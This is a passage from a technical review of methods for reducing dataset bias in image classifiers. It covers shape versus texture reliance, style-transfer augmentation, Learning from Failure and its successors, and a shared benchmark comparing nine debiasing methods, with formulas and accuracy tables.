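| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape and slightly lowered robustness. The four networks trained on restyled images were all more robust than the two that were not, but among those four, the networks that answered by shape more often were less robust. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that restyling works as a strong form of data augmentation and that shape bias is a by-product.

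The results don't fit the idea that avoiding texture is what matters, whether or not the network then uses shape, either. The network trained on edge maps gave 15 answers by texture, against 2 for the one trained on restyled photographs. The most robust network gave 13, but its accuracy on corrupted images was 17 points higher than the edge-map network's. These results come from small networks and few classes, although Mummadi and colleagues report the same pattern with 200 classes and with larger architectures.

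They also found that a network trained on ordinary photographs already has features for shape, but apparently gives them little weight. When they froze almost all of the network and used restyled images to adjust only the scale and shift parameters of its normalisation layers, the number of answers based on shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

It is less clear whether restyling teaches a network to use the shape of the whole object. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them can test this, because it destroys the overall shape but preserves the texture inside each square. On pictures shuffled in a 4×4 grid, Mummadi and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for a network trained on ordinary photographs and 38% for one trained on both ordinary and restyled photographs, so the second seemed to need the overall arrangement. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports the opposite for a network trained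 on Stylized-ImageNet, which was about as accurate on shuffled pictures as the baseline. A high score on the cue-conflict test may therefore mean only that the network has stopped relying on the texture applied to the picture.

### Styles from other photographs

If variety is what helps, the paintings may be unnecessary. Mummadi and colleagues also took styles from other training photographs, and this worked nearly as well. Chun and Park (2021) turned the same idea into a training method, *StyleAugment*. They argue that paintings differ so much from photographs that restyling often ruins the object, and that Stylized-ImageNet fixes one painting per picture before training starts.

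During training, StyleAugment shuffles the images in each batch, uses AdaIN to apply each shuffled image's style to the original in the same position, and keeps the original's label. The network trains on both the original and restyled batches. A dog may get the eye pattern from a butterfly's wing in one pass through the data and a different style in the next. Backgrounds change too, and one published example shows a globefish on what looks like a grass field. The method therefore alters colour and scenery as well as texture, and its user needs to assume only that style transfer changes the feature behind the bias.

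StyleAugment reached 92.6% unbiased accuracy on Bahng and colleagues' nine-class ImageNet test, about two points more than ReBias. Stylized-ImageNet reached 86.6%, which was worse than standard training. StyleAugment also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 54.2% to 65.3%. Switching to AdamP, which had also helped ReBias, added two points of unbiased accuracy and seven points on corrupted images.

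Those results are good, but they don't show that a remedy has to target texture. Mixup, a general augmentation that blends two pictures and their labels, reached 91.4% unbiased accuracy. It also beat StyleAugment on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs (33.4% to 29.6%), and on pictures with the centre blacked out (77.9% to 73.0%). StyleAugment did better on corrupted images. Chun and Park also tried a gentler style transfer that preserves edges and changes mostly colour. It improved accuracy on ordinary images but gave less robustness than AdaIN.

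### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether the bias that restyling is meant to correct exists. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two almost always agree, and a network may depend heavily on a cue that it would not follow in a conflict, perhaps because the other is more conspicuous. The test also leaves out colour.

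They also have three complaints about the images and the procedure. The "texture" taken from a picture of chairs or clocks still contains colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads this texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions receives much more of it. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

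Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. A large loss means the network relied on that cue. They weaken overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but is designed to keep edges, and they remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept on 800 photographs from 16 categories.

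| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. The same architecture does much better when trained with a modern recipe that uses more augmentation, so the weakness isn't built into it. Recent training does not always help, however, as EfficientNet shows. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, comes closest to people. Burgert and colleagues found that 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions that relied little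 on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls.

The new test contradicts the earlier work less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with the *global* shape of an object. In the new test, the basic ResNet-50 loses slightly more from smoothing than from the coarse shuffle. The case against texture bias rests on the fine shuffle, which uses a 6×6 grid of squares about 37 pixels wide. A network that fails when eyes and wheels are cut up, but not when they are moved, still classifies by local detail. Geirhos and colleagues even count a crowd of bottles, including their outlines, as a texture. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether small pieces of shape count as shape or texture.

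Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. To check for this, Burgert and colleagues drew the same lines on unshuffled pictures. On an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling. They conclude that the lines don't explain the effect, which is right, but on these figures the lines by themselves cause about half the loss. (They can also interrupt the contours of the object, so some of that half may be a real effect of shape.)

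Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can isolate the three cues completely, because each transformation only weakens the cue it targets and may introduce artefacts. They add that some modern training methods hide or replace parts of images, which resembles the shuffling test and may inflate the scores of networks trained that way.

### Replies from 2026

A loss of accuracy also depends on how much damage the transformation does. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that such figures aren't on a common scale, and that a fair comparison needs alterations that remove equal amounts of information about the category.

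To estimate that amount, they describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and use the unaltered pictures to find the directions that best separate the 16 categories. Let J be the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by an alteration is then

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0 if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred the pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths, and compared results at similar SDI. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

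This reverses the 2025 conclusion, but two things changed between the studies. Jiang and colleagues matched the damage and also replaced shuffling with smooth warping. Warping leaves contours bent but connected, so it would disrupt a network that depends on local shape much less than shuffling does. Blur also harms shape, and it cut one of their two shape measures to 57% of its original value. They limit their claim to the alterations they tested, and the criticism of unmatched comparisons is valid whether or not the reversal holds.

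Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree with Burgert and colleagues about the cue-conflict test and add objections to its score. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, though the second recognises ten times as many of each. The score also depends on which answers the test allows. Convolutional networks averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture when they had to choose from preselected labels, and 4% and 21% when they could give any ImageNet label. Those averages would give a shape bias of 40% in the first case and 16% in the second. People had trouble too, and agreed poorly about which texture an image contained.

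The replacement test shows one clear cue at a time, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. It scores how high the correct label ranks among all the network's guesses. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Networks trained on pictures with conflicting cues, the approach behind Stylized-ImageNet, shift significantly towards shape. But a test with one cue per image measures which cues a network can recognise, not which it relies on when a photograph contains both. The 0.49 also depends partly on how easy the chosen categories are.

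On ordinary photographs, a standard network uses a lot of local detail, but whether texture or local shape contributes more depends on the test. The case for correcting texture bias is therefore weaker than it appeared from the original 22% figure.

### Medical and satellite images

The suppression test needs no hybrid pictures, so one can run it on any kind of image. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 on five data sets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. To compare data sets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

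$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

For ImageNet, the average over classes was 0.62 with texture weakened and 0.24 with local shape weakened. The order was the same for the other everyday data sets. Texture mattered little in networks pretrained on ImageNet, but networks trained from scratch depended more on texture and colour. In Burgert and colleagues' curves comparing domains, medical networks lost the most when colour was removed, and satellite networks lost the most when texture was weakened.

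Average results for medical images obscure large differences between datasets. Weakening texture clearly hurt performance on tissue slides and blood cells, but had little effect on photographs of skin lesions or the retina. Removing colour could not affect results on the chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite results were more uniform, with large losses on all five datasets when texture was weakened. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet training lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was weakened than those trained from scratch.

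Restyling can only correct a network that uses texture, so it is unlikely to help the skin and retina networks. It might harm them, because AdaIN also changes colour, which may be part of the diagnosis. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work on skin lesions that warns against pushing networks towards shape for a similar reason. They did not train on restyled medical or satellite images, so these predictions are untested.

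The satellite networks rely on texture the most, but they are not necessarily the best candidates for training on restyled images. A ploughed field or a residential area is largely a texture when seen from above, and a network that ignored it would lose much of what defines the class. The suppression test measures how much a network uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether that use is a mistake.

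## Treating whatever is learned first as the bias

ReBias, HEX and restyling require a person to decide beforehand that the bias is a colour or a texture. Learning from Failure requires only that the bias be easier to learn than the intended feature, so that a network picks it up first. A user has to judge whether this assumption holds for the data, which Nam and colleagues describe as yes-or-no knowledge, but doesn't have to name the bias.

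### Which feature a network learns first

Nam and colleagues coloured MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour 99% of the time, then trained networks to name either the digit or the colour. Standard training reached 50.3% unbiased accuracy at naming the digit, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. For naming the colour, where the digit was the bias attribute, the figures were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it substantially reduced accuracy only when the network had to name the digit.

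Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, after giving each class its own type of image corruption, such as frost or fog. This correlation between class and corruption cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but cut accuracy at naming the corruption only from 99.6% to 98.3%. They call a bias *malignant* if it lowers unbiased accuracy and *benign* if it doesn't.

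Malignant and benign biases also produce different loss curves during training. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly drops to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises before it falls. With a benign bias, the two curves are nearly indistinguishable. Someone who doesn't know what the bias is can therefore find the conflicting examples by looking for those the network gets wrong early in training.

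All of these experiments pair an easy attribute, such as a colour or a layer of frost, with a much harder one, such as the shape of a digit or a horse. They support the claim that a much easier attribute is learned first, but they don't show how much easier it has to be.

### Making one network as biased as possible

Learning from Failure trains two networks together on the same batches. The first is meant to learn only the bias, and the second is meant to learn from the examples the first gets wrong.

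An ordinary network makes a poor detector of the bias because it eventually learns some of the intended feature as well. Nam and colleagues therefore train the first network with *generalised cross-entropy*. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, the loss is

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters θ gives

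$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}=p^{\,q}\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right)=p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

so each example has its ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example predicted at 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one predicted at 0.1 keeps 20%.

The hard example loses its influence gradually. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for the example at 0.1 as for the one at 0.9. Under the new loss, it is about twice as large (0.18 against 0.093). But if the hard example's probability falls to 0.01, the new loss keeps only 4% of its cross-entropy gradient, leaving it with less than half the gradient of the easy example. A small early reliance on colour therefore reinforces itself.

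Nam and colleagues took this loss and the value 0.7 from work on mislabelled data, where the aim was to stop a network from fitting wrong labels. A network that has learned colour treats a three in the seven's colour just like a mislabelled seven. The loss suppresses both, so the first network fails on any mislabelled examples as well as the bias-conflicting ones.

The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example x with label y has the weight

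$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where f_B is the biased network and f_D the second, debiased one. Take a three in its usual colour, to which the biased network gives a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network 0.8. The losses are 0.010 and 0.223, so the weight is 0.04. For a three in the seven's colour, suppose the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.5. The losses are 3.91 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.85, about twenty times as large.

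With 99 aligned examples for every conflicting one, a factor of twenty isn't enough to reverse the balance. The aligned examples would still have a total weight of about 4.3, against 0.85. If the biased network becomes more confident and gives them 0.999, their total drops to 0.44, and the conflicting example outweighs them. The method thus depends on a first network that is nearly certain about aligned examples and stays wrong about the others. (Single losses are noisy, so the weights use a running average of each example's loss.)

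Learning from Failure depends on both its generalised loss and its weighting. With 1% conflicting images, it reached 74.0% unbiased accuracy on the coloured digits. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than standard training. When they replaced the weighting with RUBi's way of combining the two networks, accuracy was 52.4%.

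### Making new counterexamples

Weighting can make six images of a green three count as much as six thousand, but the network still trains on only six shapes. Lee and colleagues tested whether this limits the method. Using the true bias labels, they separately varied the number of different conflicting images and how often these images appeared in training. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Conflicting images available | Share of each batch | Coloured digits | Corrupted photographs |
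| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the data | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 1% of the data | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% of the data | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 5% of the data | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Conflicting images helped more when many different ones were shown rarely than when a few were shown constantly. The 78.0% figure varied by 6 points between runs, but the order is the same for both kinds of data. Reweighting alone therefore leaves much room for improvement, and Lee and colleagues try to improve on it by making new conflicting examples out of aligned ones.

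Their method has two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. One is meant to record the intrinsic features and the other the bias. Two classifiers each receive both lists. The bias side trains with generalised cross-entropy, and the intrinsic side with the relative-difficulty weights from Learning from Failure. Each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder, which helps keep the two kinds of feature apart.

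After 10,000 training steps, the method starts to shuffle the bias features within each batch. This can pair the shape features of a green three with the colour features of a red seven. The intrinsic classifier must then predict "three" and the bias classifier "seven". Both images were aligned, but their combined features form a conflicting example that was not in the data. The delay matters because the encoders first have to learn to separate shape from colour. On the coloured digits, unbiased accuracy was 74.0% without shuffling, 72.3% with shuffling from the start, and 81.7% with delayed shuffling.

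Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, swap the bias between whole pictures instead. They train a biased classifier with the same generalised loss and give each training image x the score

$$s(x)=\left|\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction correct}]-p_{\max}(x)\,\right|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and p_max is the probability of the predicted class. A correct answer at 0.98 scores 0.02, a correct but hesitant one at 0.6 scores 0.4, and a wrong one at 0.95 scores 0.95. Images above the average score count as conflicting.

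An image-translation network then redraws each aligned image in the style of a conflicting one. To transfer the bias rather than the whole picture's style, BiaSwap compares styles mainly in the regions the biased classifier used for its prediction. In one published example, a young woman with sunglasses becomes a young man who still wears sunglasses and smiles. A final classifier trains on the original and redrawn images together.

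Removing the choice of regions lowered unbiased accuracy only from 86.0% to 84.2% on the digits, where the colour is easy to locate, but from 58.9% to 51.2% on faces with gender as the bias. Pairing images without first separating aligned from conflicting ones gave much lower accuracy, 43.0% on digits and 45.0% on faces, because most pairs then consist of two aligned images and produce another aligned image.

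### Scores against the tailored methods

The papers on all three general methods compare them with tailored ones. The next table gives unbiased accuracy when 1% of images conflict with the bias. The digits themselves are coloured here, whereas Bahng and colleagues coloured the background. The corruptions and networks also vary, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Colour, Nam and colleagues | Colour, Lee and colleagues | Colour, Kim and colleagues | Corruption, Nam and colleagues | Corruption, Lee and colleagues | Corruption, Kim and colleagues |
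| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 50.3% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 24.5% |
| HEX (tailored) | 52.0% | 43.7% | – | 16.6% | 14.8% | – |
| ReBias (tailored) | – | 87.4% | 84.2% | – | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO (bias labels) | 71.3% | – | – | 32.1% | – | – |
| Learning from Failure | 74.0% | 61.9% | 70.1% | 41.4% | 33.1% | 29.3% |
| Feature swapping | – | 81.7% | – | – | 36.5% | – |
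| BiaSwap | – | – | 83.7% | – | – | 32.5% |

ReBias is the best method against colour in both papers that include it, and about as good as no debiasing against corruption. This looks like the pattern one would expect from a tailored method, very good on one form of bias and useless on another, but there are problems with both parts of that reading.

For the coloured digits, Kim and colleagues report that ReBias used a convolutional network while the other methods used a simpler network without convolutions, so some of its lead may come from the better network. ReBias lost that lead when the bias was strongest, with 0.5% conflicting images. Kim and colleagues measured 62.8% for ReBias and 85.8% for BiaSwap in that setting.

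On corrupted images, ReBias did help when the bias was weaker. With 5% conflicting images, it scored 45.5% in Kim and colleagues' tests, the best of any method there, against 35.7% for standard training. Its weak results at 1% may also be due to the choice of restricted network. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and BagNet18, which Bahng and colleagues used for photographs, has a receptive field of 43 pixels. If the comparison used BagNet18, the restricted network could use the whole image and was no longer limited to texture.

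No independent group produced these numbers. Nam and colleagues ran the rival methods in their tables themselves, and Kim and colleagues reimplemented Learning from Failure and ReBias. Lee and colleagues don't state who ran the rival methods in theirs. All three BiaSwap authors also worked on feature swapping, and one of them, Jaegul Choo, co-wrote ReBias, so the people testing BiaSwap were familiar with at least that rival.

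Group DRO scores lower than Learning from Failure in the first column even though it receives the true colours. Knowing the bias is unlikely to be a disadvantage. The network could easily have memorised the images in the rare groups, since each group has only about six. Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO works poorly in large networks unless training stops early, and Nam and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the digits and 200 through the photographs.

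Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report 36.5% for their method, feature swapping, on corrupted photographs in the main comparison, but 52.3% in a test of its components, apparently for the same setting. In a supplement, they use the two sets of corruptions that Nam and colleagues chose. There, feature swapping beats Learning from Failure by only 1.3 and 2.9 points when 1% of the training examples conflict with the bias.

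### Faces and actions

Two more data sets are closer to real use. In one, the task is to tell young faces from old, but most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The other, biased action recognition (BAR), has six actions, each usually seen in one kind of place, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water. Nam and colleagues had crowd workers sort the pictures, then put the 1,941 typical ones into the training set and 654 unusual ones into the test set. All scores here are for bias-conflicting images only.

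| Method | Faces, Lee and colleagues | Faces, Kim and colleagues | Actions, Nam and colleagues | Actions, Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 56.9% | 51.0% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| ReBias | 59.5% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 39.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 62.2% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 52.1% |
| Feature swapping | 63.9% | – | – | – |
| BiaSwap | – | 58.9% | – | 52.4% |

The general methods are ahead in every column, but by much less than on the digits. On actions, ReBias scored 8 points above standard training when Nam and colleagues ran it, but 10 points below when Kim and colleagues did. Between the same two papers, the gain from Learning from Failure fell from 11 points to less than 3. These differences between runs of the same method are too large for the table to show whether place is a bias that ReBias handles.

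Surprisingly, Learning from Failure helps on actions even though the training set was designed to have no conflicting images. Kim and colleagues argue that some of the typical pictures are still less typical than others. The climbing pictures that their score marked as conflicting included some with a lot of sky or with rock that wasn't brown.

Testing only on conflicting images misses any loss of accuracy on aligned images. On faces, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting images from 51.0% to 55.6%, but Kim and colleagues found that its accuracy on aligned images was 59.9%, compared with 98.6% for standard training. The average across the two halves is 57.7% for Learning from Failure and 74.8% for standard training. Random guessing would score 50% on both halves, so by this test the method removed most of the network's ability to judge age from these pictures. BiaSwap scored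 99.1% on aligned images and averaged 79.0%.

The same thing happened on the coloured digits, though less severely. Kim and colleagues measured 62.3% accuracy on images with the usual colours for Learning from Failure, against 98.5% for BiaSwap. Nam and colleagues' results are consistent with this. One in ten of their unbiased test images is aligned, so an overall accuracy of 74.0%, with 74.2% on the conflicting images, implies about 72% on the aligned ones. Learning from Failure gives aligned images such low weights that the second network learns little from most of the data.

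Nam and colleagues report a clearer success on CelebA. With blond hair as the label and gender as the bias, Learning from Failure raised unbiased accuracy from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to the 85.4% that Group DRO reached with true gender labels. With heavy make-up as the label, the gain was smaller, from 62.0% to 66.2%. Group DRO had a lower unbiased accuracy of 64.9%, but it scored 50.2% on the conflicting images, compared with 45.5% for Learning from Failure.

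Kim and colleagues also applied a remedy for texture bias to other biases by restyling each data set with paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Unbiased accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.8% on digits and from 74.9% to 69.9% on faces, and rose by one point on actions. Restyling changes colours as well as textures, so it might have reduced the colour bias in the digits, but it can also damage their shapes. One published example is a pink eight that is hardly recognisable. On faces, restyling changes the skin texture but leaves the person's gender visible.

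### When the first feature isn't the bias

Nahon and colleagues object that the first features a network learns aren't guaranteed to be the biased ones. Most of these data sets have true bias labels, so researchers can test this objection by checking what the biased networks have learned.

On the coloured digits with 1% conflicting images, the bias classifier of Lee and colleagues identified the colour 98% of the time. On corrupted photographs, it identified the corruption 74% of the time. On faces, it identified gender 49% of the time, no better than guessing, so it hadn't learned a usable measure of gender. Feature swapping still improved accuracy on conflicting faces by 7 points, probably for some reason other than separating gender from age.

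Kim and colleagues measured how well their score separates aligned from conflicting images. They combined precision (the share of images assigned to a group that belong in it) and recall (the share of a group's images that the method finds) into one figure and averaged it over the two groups. The average was 95% for colour, 66% for corruption and 68% for gender. Both tests suggest that treating the first feature learned as the bias works very well for colour but much less well for the biases that general-purpose methods are supposed to handle.

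A different failure occurs if the easy feature is the one the user wants. Nam and colleagues set up this case by making colour the target and digit the bias, but they tried only standard training on it. Learning from Failure would probably have done no harm there, because its biased network would learn colour, which gives the right label for every image, including the conflicting ones. The network would make no errors on the conflicting images, so the method would weight them much like the aligned ones.

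That depends on the intended feature always giving the right label, as it does in all the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments. The bias gives the right label 99% of the time, so a method can in principle tell the two apart because only the bias has exceptions. In the example of Lin and colleagues, both features have exceptions. One matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, and the same training data could arise whichever feature is the cause.

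Learning speed can't resolve this ambiguity. If the data are the same whether the 85% feature is the cause or the bias, a training method will produce the same classifier in both cases. If that feature is the easier one to learn, it is easier in both cases, so Learning from Failure will discard it even when it is the cause.

Treating whatever is learned first as the bias can hurt performance when that assumption is false. On the red and green digits of Lin and colleagues, where colour was the intended feature, Learning from Failure did six points worse than standard training. A network that had correctly learned colour would fail on exactly the images that were deliberately mislabelled. Learning from Failure would then give those wrong labels extra weight, which may explain the worse result.

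Noisy labels are a problem even when the easy feature is the bias. The digits used by Nam and colleagues have no added label noise, so the 74.0% accuracy on them doesn't carry over to data where many of the examples a biased network gets wrong are mislabelled.

### The price of guessing the bias labels

De Moura Matos and colleagues measured how much knowing the bias helps by running one method, BISE (bias-invariant subnetwork extraction), with true bias labels and then with guessed ones. This is a better measurement than comparing Group DRO with Learning from Failure, because those two methods also differ in other ways.

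BISE starts from a network that has already gone through standard training and leaves its weights alone. It learns only which of the network's filters to switch off. With true labels, it does this by minimising

$$J=\mathcal{L}_r(\hat y,y)+\gamma\, I(\hat b,b)$$

The first term is the classification loss, reweighted so that rare combinations of class and bias attribute count as much as common ones. The second term uses an extra classifier that predicts the bias attribute b from the network's features. I is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values of b, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and γ is the term's weight. Switching off filters that carry the bias lowers I.

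Most of BISE's improvement in accuracy comes from the reweighting. On colour-biased MNIST with 1% conflicting images, it scored 91.9% with neither the reweighting nor the information term, 96.0% with reweighting alone, 91.1% with the information term alone and 96.1% with both. The information term mainly makes the resulting network smaller.

De Moura Matos and colleagues avoid the need for bias labels by training a second network on the same task for one pass through the data and using its predictions as the labels. On CelebA, again with gender as the bias, BISE treats a person as a woman if the second network predicts blond hair, and otherwise as a man. Many dark-haired women are therefore grouped with the men. These labels are a poor record of gender, but they do single out faces that the second network misclassifies, such as a blond man classified as dark-haired.

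The table gives unbiased accuracy on CelebA. BISE produces a series of candidate networks, and a user can choose the one that performs best on a validation set or take the last one.

| Bias labels | Best on validation set | Last network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Guessed | 87.5% | 85.1% |

Standard training scored 76.5%. When the network is chosen on unbiased validation data, guessing the bias instead of knowing it lowers BISE's score by 2.2 points, so BISE keeps about five-sixths of its improvement over standard training. Without that validation, the score drops by 5.0 points and BISE keeps a little under two-thirds of the improvement. The result without validation is the better estimate for someone who doesn't know the bias, because making validation data unbiased requires knowing what to balance.

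Even 5.0 points may be too low, because the scores with guessed labels are averages over the three best random seeds. De Moura Matos and colleagues don't describe selecting seeds for the scores with true labels. The scores also vary by around two points between runs, so the first difference could be due to chance.

On colour-biased MNIST, BISE is almost as accurate with guessed bias labels as with true ones. Using guessed labels lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.8% when 1% of training images conflicted with the bias, from 92.2% to 92.0% at 0.5%, and from 90.8% to 90.4% at 0.3%. After one pass through the data, the second network's predictions match the background colour almost perfectly, so the guessed labels are nearly the same as the true ones.

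De Moura Matos and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the true colour labels with random ones. BISE still did at least slightly better than standard training at every level of noise. But adding random errors doesn't test for the errors in guessed labels, which are concentrated on examples that are easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the bias, such as poor lighting or hair that is neither clearly blond nor clearly dark.

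## Nine methods compared on colour, gender and background bias

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods compared, and each paper uses its own networks and tuning. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee and colleagues ran standard training and eight debiasing methods under shared conditions. Three of the four authors also worked on two of the methods, feature swapping and BiasEnsemble, so they are not quite neutral.

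### The methods and the data

The benchmark has four data sets: the coloured digits from the feature-swapping paper, with the colour on the digit itself; the young and old faces, with gender as the bias; Waterbirds; and the action photographs, with place as the bias. Lee and colleagues varied the share of bias-conflicting examples from 0.5% to 20% and trained every method five times in each setting.

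Two of the methods, Learning Not to Learn (LNL) and EnD, need bias labels. LNL trains an extra classifier to predict the bias attribute and removes the information that classifier uses from the network's features. EnD pushes apart the features of images with the same bias attribute and pulls together those of images with the same class but different bias attributes.

Three methods (HEX, ReBias and SoftCon) require the form of the bias to be known but don't require bias labels. SoftCon pulls together the features of images from the same class, most strongly for pairs that a separate bias-detecting network represents differently.

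Learning from Failure, feature swapping and BiasEnsemble are general-purpose methods. BiasEnsemble tries to increase the bias of the first network in methods like Learning from Failure, so that the network's mistakes better identify the images that conflict with the bias.

### Choosing when to stop

People usually keep the network from the point in training where accuracy is highest on validation images, which are mostly bias-aligned. In *DebiasBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the benchmark, Learning from Failure's validation accuracy on coloured digits peaked at 92.8% after 1,500 of 50,000 updates. This rule would select that network, which had 32.5% accuracy on the unbiased test set, although test accuracy later reached 74.7%.

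The later version therefore uses the *align-conflict score*. If a is the accuracy on aligned validation images and c the accuracy on conflicting ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A network with accuracies of 99% and 10% scores 18%, while one with 80% and 60% scores 69%. On digits, where 0.5% of examples conflicted with the bias, choosing by this score instead of validation accuracy raised the nine methods' average unbiased accuracy from 32.0% to 41.3%. It made no difference on faces with the same share of conflicting examples.

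The score requires someone to mark which validation images conflict with the bias, so even the general-purpose methods get some bias labels here. The score is also noisy when conflicting images are rare. At a 0.5% share, the validation sets contain 30 conflicting digits, 10 faces and 6 birds, so getting one more bird right raises c by 17 points.

### Results under strong bias

The table gives unbiased accuracy when 0.5% of examples conflict with the bias, or 1% for the action photographs. The action photographs have no bias labels for training, so LNL and EnD could not run on them.

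| Method | Knowledge used in training | Digits (colour) | Faces (gender) | Birds | Actions (place) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | 34.6% | 73.5% | 64.2% | 81.4% |
| LNL | Labels | 34.5% | 76.2% | 65.2% | – |
| EnD | Labels | 36.7% | 75.4% | 65.5% | – |
| HEX | Form | 24.6% | 76.1% | 70.1% | 80.6% |
| ReBias | Form | 21.6% | 76.6% | 66.6% | 81.9% |
| SoftCon | Form | 31.3% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
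| Learning from Failure | None | 62.0% | 73.1% | 59.8% | 82.1% |
| Feature swapping | None | 60.0% | 71.7% | 66.6% | 82.8% |
| BiasEnsemble | None | 66.7% | 69.6% | 61.7% | 82.5% |

These results are almost the reverse of what the methods' designs suggest. ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues built for colour and texture, is the worst method on colour and the best on gender. The general-purpose methods are far ahead on colour but no better than standard training on gender.

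Unbiased accuracy combines aligned and conflicting images, so it hides how well a method does on each. The next table separates them for five methods, again at a 0.5% share. The aligned figures are calculated from the published accuracies and the make-up of the test sets, in which about 10% of the digits and half of the faces and birds are aligned.

| Method | Digits: aligned | Digits: conflicting | Faces: aligned | Faces: conflicting | Birds: aligned | Birds: conflicting |
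| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 100% | 27% | 98% | 49% | 91% | 37% |
| HEX | 100% | 16% | 99% | 53% | 86% | 54% |
| ReBias | 100% | 13% | 99% | 55% | 91% | 43% |
| SoftCon | 100% | 23% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Learning from Failure | 88% | 59% | 94% | 53% | 64% | 56% |

### Why ReBias fails on colour here

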